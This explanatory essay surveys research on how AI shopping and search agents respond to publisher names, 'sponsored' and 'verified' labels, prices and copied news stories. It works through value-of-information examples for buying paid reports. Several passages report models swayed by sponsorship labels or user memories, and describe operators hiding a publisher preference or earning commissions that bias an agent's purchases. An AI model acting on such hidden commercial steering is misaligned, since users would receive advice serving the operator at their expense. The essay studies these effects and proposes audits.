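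The distrust memory raised citations of the misinformation articles by 6.3 percentage points on average, but only Opus 5.5's increase was statistically significant by itself. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on preferred publishers. When Hagar reanalysed the three Claude models with a different statistical method, the estimated increase was 6.5 points, with a plausible range from −1.1 to 13.8. Citations counted even when the answer criticised the article, and they rarely came among the first three. The memory also described the user as developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, so distrust of the media may not have caused the increase.

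Giving the models a memory that the user was a Republican moved their citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat produced a smaller shift that was not statistically significant, perhaps because all six models' first citations already leaned left without any memory. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect on average, which suggests that the content of the other memories mattered.

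### Sponsored, endorsed and verified

The clearest evidence on commercial labels comes from a mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues. They assigned labels to products at random, so differences in quality can't explain the results. The table shows how each label changes the chance that a model chooses a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Model | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" |
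|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The platform's endorsement had a much larger effect than the advertising label. A seller that gained the "Overall Pick" label could raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales. Each label's effect was in the same direction when the agent received a plain data list, much like a licensed feed, instead of a web page. But these were 2025 models choosing products, and a model may treat a label on a news article differently.

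The closest experiments on text vary the supposed author. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked AI models to choose between passages written by people and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 62.7% when it was falsely labeled as human-written. When the author was described as "an award-winning AI", they still chose its passage only 41.0% of the time.

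A label can change how a model rates a text without changing what the model does with it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models either that they had written a proposed answer or that another model had. Across 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself. But in a matched test of wrong answers, all 34 versions corrected every error under either label. The errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but a test of "licensed" labels should still measure what models do with a text as well as how they rate it. A slightly higher rating does little harm if the model still notices that a licensed article gives the wrong recall date.

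*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about a comment's source biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models' judgements. A "Sponsored" label gives people limited protection from a persuasive assistant. In the e-book experiments mentioned earlier, from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the assistant promoted sponsored books, even with a label and a warning, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first.

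*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, warns that a "verified" label can keep its influence after the checks behind it have become cursory. Students in the study trusted the label because they knew the tutor who had done the checking. The paper recommends recording who checked what, and when. An agent could use the same kind of record to judge a crash test labelled "verified".

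### Prices and a missing experiment

AI shopping agents can react to prices much more strongly than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, price shifted people's choices by 9.4 percentage points, compared with the 93-point effect on Llama 4 Maverick described earlier. Models also differ in how strongly they respond to price. On the same hotel-booking tasks in *PriceBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393 because it gave more weight to quality than to price.

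These results concern what an agent buys, not how much it believes an article after buying it. The nearest thing to evidence on belief is that Llama 2, an old model, tended to avoid buying very cheap passages in the simulated market. No published experiment appears to test whether a "premium" or "licensed" label, or a price, changes how much a current model believes the same text.

Such an experiment could use two equally plausible reports about an invented car seat, one saying that the buckle held in a crash test and the other that it opened. The researchers would label one report as free, licensed, premium, verified or sponsored, or price it at ten cents or five dollars, and leave the other unlabelled. Each label would appear equally often on each report and in each position. The agent should receive both reports already paid for, because otherwise it might avoid the expensive one to save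 money. A meaningless label, such as a catalogue number, would serve the same purpose as Hagar's houseplant.

The main measure would be which result the agent tells the parent. If labels have no effect, the agent should repeat the labelled report's claim about half the time. Detecting a rise to 55% would take roughly 800 answers per label. These should be spread over many invented products, because repeated answers to one question are not independent. A second set of reports should contain errors that the agent could find by checking the figures, to test whether a "premium" label makes it miss them.

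### When a name deserves trust

An agent can reasonably give weight to a publisher's name when it reflects a track record that the agent can't easily inspect. An agent can't repeat a crash test, but if a magazine has published 300 tests and had to correct only two, its name is good evidence that its next test is accurate. The record should concern the same kind of claim, so the magazine's crash-test record is weak evidence that its election coverage is accurate.

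A good reputation can also give a publisher a reason to stay accurate, if buyers leave when quality slips. *Quality at Stale Prices* (2025) cites a 1983 model by Shapiro in which the higher price of a good product partly repays the seller for building its reputation. But a preference that a language model learned in training doesn't weaken when the publisher makes a mistake, and it can persist until someone retrains the model or gives it a more recent record of the publisher's accuracy.

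Models' preference for certain publisher names makes those names worth money. Suppose 100,000 agents a month each buy one of two equally good crash-test reports, both priced at ten cents. If a favoured name raises one magazine's share of sales from 50% to 65%, the magazine earns an extra $1,500 a month. Someone could buy the magazine, close its laboratory and keep collecting that extra revenue for as long as models favour the name.

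An impostor could also imitate a publisher's name. Khan and colleagues found that models generally treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if they looked similar. GPT-4.1 Nano, however, favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and 53% under its real handle, @apfactcheck. A model that relies on appearance could rate a genuine account too low and a convincing fake too high, although the researchers didn't test fake outlets. Software can reduce this risk by checking the site's domain or signature before it shows the model a name.

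The company that operates an agent can write a preference for a publisher into the agent's settings without buying or imitating anything, and a fixed-fee licence with that publisher gives it a reason to do so. Hagar tested memories about which publisher a user "likes to read", rather than commercial instructions, but an operator could insert the same sentence and the user might never see it.

Instructions also seem to add a preference more easily than they remove one. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%, but their instruction to ignore outlets' reputations had little effect. An auditor could detect an operator's preference by asking the same questions with and without the hidden instruction, keeping the search results fixed. For a commercial product, the auditor would usually need the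 operator's cooperation.

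## What an agent should buy and how far to believe it

Buying a paid report makes sense for an agent if the value of information exceeds the price. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. How far the agent should believe the report after reading it depends on how much more likely the report is if its claim is true than if it is false.

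### What a report is worth

Suppose a shopping agent is considering a refurbished laptop. If the laptop is good, buying it leaves the user $200 better off. If it is faulty, the user loses $300. About 70% of such laptops are good, so buying one without a report is worth $50 on average:

0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $300 = $50

An independent inspector sells a report that is right about 90% of good laptops and 90% of faulty ones. If the agent buys only a laptop that passes, the average result is:

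0.7 × 0.9 × $200 − 0.3 × 0.1 × $300 = $117

The inspection therefore adds $67, and if no other report is available, the agent should buy it at any price below that. The table compares the inspection with a free review that is right 80% of the time and a free report funded by the seller, which passes 95% of good laptops and 60% of faulty ones.

| Report | Average result | Value added | Chance the laptop is good after a pass | Chance after a fail |
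|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | – | – | – |
| Paid inspection | $117 | $67 | 95% | 21% |
| Free review | $94 | $44 | 90% | 37% |
| Seller-funded report | $79 | $29 | 79% | 23% |

The last two columns show how far to believe each report. Before any report, the odds that the laptop is good are 7 to 3. A good laptop is nine times as likely as a faulty one to pass the inspection, so a pass raises the odds to 63 to 3, a probability of about 95%. A pass from the seller-funded report multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, because most faulty laptops pass too. A fail from that report lowers the odds almost as much as a fail from the inspector, since a report biased toward the seller rarely fails a good laptop.

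The calculation of belief doesn't include the inspection's price, so an agent that paid $5 and an agent that paid $50 should both put the chance at 95% after a pass. Before buying, an agent may use the price to help estimate the seller's accuracy. If it then gives the report extra weight for being expensive, it counts the price twice.

A report is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. The laptop is worth buying if its chance of being good exceeds 60%. If 95% of such laptops were good, the chance after a failed inspection would still be 68%, so the agent would buy the laptop whatever the inspector found. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test AI agents. Software calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The test includes facts that wouldn't change the plan, to catch agents that ask about everything.

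The agent can also limit what it pays for a report without knowing how accurate the report is. A perfect report would let it buy every good laptop and no faulty ones, for an average gain of $140. That is $90 more than it would gain by buying without a report, so no report on this laptop is worth more than $90.

### Paying after reading a free review

The inspection is worth much less to an agent that has already read the free review. If the two make their errors independently, 1,000 laptops divide as follows:

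| Free review | Inspection | Good laptops | Faulty laptops | Total result of buying them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 504 | 6 | $99,000 |
| Pass | Fail | 56 | 54 | −$5,000 |
| Fail | Pass | 126 | 24 | $18,000 |
| Fail | Fail | 14 | 216 | −$62,000 |

An agent with both reports buys the laptops in the first and third rows and gains $117,000, or $117 per laptop. With the free review alone, it would gain $94 per laptop, so the inspection adds only $23.

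In every row, the agent follows the inspection's recommendation, so the free review doesn't change this decision once the agent has the inspection. But reading the review first helps the agent decide whether to pay for the inspection. The inspection saves about $8 per laptop after a favourable review ($5,000 across 620 laptops) and gains about $47 per laptop after an unfavourable one ($18,000 across 380 laptops).

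If the inspection costs $20, the agent should therefore buy it only when the free review is unfavourable. This earns about $104 per laptop after paying for inspections, compared with $97 for an agent that always buys the inspection and never reads the review.

Real agents have to estimate the 70% and the error rates, and a bad estimate can make the calculation misleading. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that well-calibrated starting probabilities are key to language models deciding well whether more information is worth getting. There is also some evidence that the calculation itself helps. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. The agent faced the same kind of choice as a buyer, though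 a question took the user's attention rather than money.

### Twenty copies and one witness

If the paid site resells the free review, the extra $23 disappears. Copied reports likewise add no evidence. Suppose 20 websites report that the laptop passed a test, and each is right 80% of the time. If each site ran its own test, every pass would multiply the odds that the laptop is good by four, and the agent could be practically certain of it. If all 20 repeat one news agency's story, the odds are multiplied only once, which raises the probability to about 90%. Repetition on this scale is normal in some subjects. In the war-news test described earlier, the average cited fact or comment had about 22 publishers.

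Many sources are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources with equally large, normally distributed errors. If k sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] independent sources

With 20 outlets, the result is 1.1 if the correlation is 0.9 and 1.9 if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more outlets can't raise the result above two. Pass-or-fail reports don't have normally distributed errors, so the formula is only a rough guide for the laptop.

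An agent also has to find out which sources are copies. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives its evaluating model a useful rule: "trace the EVIDENCE ROOT, not the outlet". Under this rule, two articles are independent if they rest on separate interviews, experiments or datasets, whatever sites they appear on. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which two claims count as independent only if the agent can identify acceptable origins for both and they have none in common. This prevents copies from counting as confirmation, but it also means that an article of unknown origin confirms nothing. Since agents rarely receive provenance records, they would discount many articles that are in fact independent.

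### How models count copies

Language models often treat copies as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to match 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 with a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the articles' counterparts. In a smaller set labelled by type, fewer than half of the real copies were news agency stories. Most of the others came from newspapers with the same owner or from syndication, so an AI agent that looked only for a news agency's name would miss them.

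Four models then read 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share each model accepted. For the last column, each model also read a note that all three reports were reprints of one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

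The note had no effect on the two smaller models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including all the true ones, although three copies of a report should be about as convincing as one. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

Removing copies before the model sees them worked better than labelling them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Software that compares wording missed every article that a language model had rewritten, so they added a check for names and figures that didn't appear in the earlier article. A rewriter could partly defeat this check by inventing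 such details, which raised phi4's acceptance of lies to 34%. The check also recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists at different outlets had based on the same source. Outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

Training can also help. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% by retraining a small model on examples with repeated text and prompting it to consider credibility.

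Newer models can recognise that sources share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers on medical trials. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model correctly identified every time which of two new papers came from an independent trial. But when asked separately to judge the evidence after receiving a second paper from the original trial, it counted that paper as independent support every time. The same happened in the other two cases of this kind. In two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five attempts, and in none when told to group papers by trial. These cases are too few to show how common the error is.

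Telling an agent to count each source once can also make it discard real evidence. Two crash tests by one laboratory share its equipment and methods, but the second still adds some evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this with simulated reports for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent reports when their correlation was 0.3. When the reports' errors were fully independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities until the researchers told them to count each source once. Both models obeyed in all 744 cases, and their answers were then typically off by about 21 percentage points.

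The prompts in that experiment stated how reliable the reports were and how closely they were related. An agent on the web would have to guess both, so grouping reports by origin is sound advice. However, the agent should discard only exact or near-exact copies. It should keep further work from the same laboratory but give it less weight.

A model's training data may include the same news agency story that a retrieved article is based on, so the model's knowledge and the article may share an origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often when they already found the wrong answer plausible. So a paid article that agrees with the model's first guess is weaker confirmation than it seems.

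### How agents spend a budget

Experiments with priced sources suggest that many agents don't yet weigh cost against value. In *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (June 2026) divided a collection of web text into three cost tiers. Passages from open sites such as Wikipedia were free, those from ordinary websites cost one unit, and those from professional or restricted sites cost four. For medical questions, they added textbooks to the most expensive tier.

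One study compared five fixed rules for choosing passages, such as taking the most relevant ones the budget allowed or those with the most relevance per unit of cost. No rule was best in every case. The study also tested each rule on five sets of questions while raising the budget in steps from 0 to 30. Quality did not rise steadily with the budget for any of the 25 combinations of rule and question set, with either of the two models tested. On one set of medical questions, a rule that chose by relevance scored 84 with a budget of 5 and 79 with a budget of 30.

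One reason is that the model never received more than 30 passages. A larger budget mostly replaced free passages with expensive ones, which were not necessarily more useful.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also let an agent decide after each passage whether to fetch another, and from which tier. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B scored 49.93 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct wording, spending an average of 0.50 units per question. The best fixed rule scored 45.19 with a budget of 15.

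The saving is more convincing than the improvement in quality. The agent was tested on only 100 questions, so its score has a margin of error of 8.65 points. It scored 45.20 when its budget rose from 20 to 30. It also did much worse than the best fixed rule on questions that required several linked facts (30.34 against 40.90), perhaps because it could search only with the original question.

An agent using another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to spend its whole budget. In one medical case, both agents retrieved a relevant textbook passage for four units. The Qwen agent then answered immediately, while the Llama agent kept buying until it had spent all 40 units of its budget.

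The costs in this experiment are crude. GPT-4.1 mini assigned cost tiers to the 20,000 largest sites based on their names. The researchers assigned tiers to the smaller sites, which supplied about 27% of the text, at random in the same proportions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models spend than about whether paid sources are worth their price.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents buy expensive research when they need it. It priced a local search at 18 units, a web search at 70 and a deep-research tool at 260. In 115 tasks, only the deep-research tool could find the missing evidence, and the full route to the answer cost about 322 units.

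Of 115 tasks, GPT-5.4 used the tool in none at a budget of 202, one at 370 and three at 644. Avoiding the tool made sense at the lowest budget, which couldn't cover the full route, but not at the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bought more than it needed. Of 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, it bought deep research in one at each of the two lower budgets and in 14 at the highest.

An agent can spend so much on cheap searches that it can't afford the one source it needs. In one task, GPT-5.4 had 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. It spent 228 on local and web searches, then gave up. The tool that would have found the answer (Marvel) cost 260 units, eight more than it had left.

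The prices were invented, each model attempted each task once per budget, and both companies have since released newer models. But the failures are informative because the agents knew the prices and the budget. Wu, Gong and colleagues conclude that an agent should estimate the value of its next action instead of working through a fixed sequence of actions from cheapest to most expensive.

### A buying procedure

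The laptop calculation and these experiments support five rules:

1. Read free primary sources first.
2. Pay only to fill a specific gap that could change the decision.
3. Find out who funded each source.
4. Look for independent confirmation when the stakes are high.
5. Tell the user what the agent did not buy.

Starting with free sources is risky because sponsors also publish for free. The rule is safest for facts that a source knows directly, such as which products a regulator has recalled, and doesn't extend to a maker's opinion of its own laptop. The free sources should also cost almost nothing to search, or the agent may repeat GPT-5.4's mistake. When an agent can tell at the start that only a paid source will have the answer, it should go straight there.

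An agent can keep its spending in proportion to what is at stake by buying only the specific information it lacks. Ventirozos and Shardlow give the example of a £15 to £35 engine belt. An agent might spend a fraction of a penny to confirm that the belt fits and £0.03 on the supplier's record of returns, but buying a full report would make no sense. They suggest the agent consult its owner when the cost of further investigation approaches the value at stake.

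An agent may not know what information it lacks. If it pays only to learn whether a laptop's battery works, it won't discover that the laptop was stolen. So for a large purchase, one broad check is often better than several narrow ones. Sellers can also learn from narrow questions what the buyer cares about. Ventirozos and Shardlow think sellers should welcome this, because an agent that has already spent £3 to £5 on a used car's records is clearly a serious customer. They also recognise that a seller who knows a buyer's limits can charge more, and they recommend ways of buying information that protect the buyer's privacy.

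An agent should use a laptop report's funding to estimate how often the report would pass a faulty laptop. Asking about funding can look like judging a claim by its author, but here the funding is evidence of how reliable the report is. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible once they learned that it was privately funded. An agent should not apply the same discount to every funded report, since even the seller-funded laptop report adds $29.

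Who funded a review also affects what the agent should buy next. If an independent review is favourable, the $20 inspection is worth only about $8, so the agent should skip it. If the seller funded the favourable review, the same inspection is worth about $42, so the agent should buy it. When the agent can't find out who paid, buying the inspection wastes $12 if the review was independent, and skipping it forfeits $22 if the seller funded the review. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the agent should buy the inspection.

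Always requiring independent confirmation works badly. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate sources had reported it blocked the half of true claims that had only one source. An agent following this rule would ignore a car seat's crash-test results if only one magazine had tested it. The rule still accepted 57% of the copied lies, because the software usually failed to recognize at least one of ten copies as a copy and counted it as a second source.

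An agent does better to treat confirmation as another purchase, which is worth more when the stakes are higher. If the gain and the loss from the laptop were ten times as large, an inspection after a favourable independent review would be worth about $81 instead of $8. The harm from acting on a false claim matters too. A single unconfirmed recall notice is enough reason to tell a parent to check the car seat, because checking is easy and an unsafe seat is dangerous. The agent should be much more cautious about relying on a single unconfirmed statement that the seat is safe.

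Ventirozos and Shardlow want buyers to know when their agent pays for data, whom it pays and how much. Users should also be told about relevant reports the agent didn't buy. For the laptop, the agent could write, "This advice is based on one free review. A $20 inspection was available, but I didn't buy it." A long list of unread articles would be useless, and a notice like this one could easily become an advertisement for the inspection, so the agent should mention only reports that could have changed its advice and say why it didn't buy them. Even then, the notice will leave out sources that blocked the search service's crawler.

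### When the operator earns from the choice

All of this assumes that the agent buys information for the user's benefit, but the company that operates the agent may have other interests. Suppose the operator takes 10% of the price of every report its agent buys. After a favourable independent review, the $20 inspection is worth only $8 to the user, but the operator still earns $2 if the agent buys it.

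A commission on the laptop creates the opposite incentive. Without a report, the agent recommends every laptop, and the operator earns a $15 commission each time. With a report, only 66% of laptops pass inspection, so the average commission falls to $9.90. The operator therefore has a reason to skip a report worth $67 to the user.

A flat monthly subscription removes both commissions, but the operator still has a conflict of interest. If it pays for reports out of the subscription, each report reduces its profit, so it may refuse to spend $20 on an inspection that is worth $47 to the user after an unfavourable review. Letting the user approve purchases from a separate budget would help, as long as the operator takes no share of those purchases.

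Product advice from chatbots can already sound personal. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to product questions. Among the responses that recommended products, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. This doesn't show that advertisers influenced the recommendations. The products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so an auditor needs many answers to the same question to tell a commercial preference from chance.

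Users can resist some of the pressure themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user instruction of about 30 tokens removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models tested, though the remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products. Such an instruction can make the agent compare products fairly, but it won't show the user which reports the agent chose not to buy. For that, the operator would have to record each report the agent considered, its price, the agent's estimate of its value and any payment the operator stood to receive. An outside auditor could then check whether these payments predict the agent's purchases better than its value estimates do.

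### Users who cannot pay

Paid sources give an advantage to people who can afford them, and free sources reduce that advantage. When the free laptop review is available, a user who can also pay for inspections does about $10 better per laptop than one who can't ($104 against $94). Without the free review, the difference is $47, because one user has the inspection and the other buys with neither. So when an independent publisher moves its free reviews behind a paywall, the users who can't pay bear most of the loss.

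Fixed prices also put people who make small purchases at a disadvantage. If the gain and the loss were only a tenth as large, the inspection would be worth $6.70, too little to justify its $20 price. Sharing the cost would help when one report covers many identical products. A $20 crash-test report comes to two cents each for 1,000 parents if the licence lets the operator reuse it, but charging for each use limits this saving.

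Paying and non-paying users already get different service in some ways. In the Resoneo test described earlier, ChatGPT opened no full pages for free accounts. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), eligible users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans may see advertisements below their answers. People with the least money to spend on information may therefore see more advertisements and get answers based on less text.

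Bandara and colleagues reject a web in which every agent pays for every query, and propose a free tier that limits how fast an agent may make requests. Someone who asks a few questions a day could then avoid paying. But a publisher would need to know how many people an operator's requests represent, and the signatures crawlers now use identify the operator, not the user. Without a trustworthy count, a large company could pass off its commercial research as requests from thousands of individual readers, and publishers would have good reason to close the free tier.
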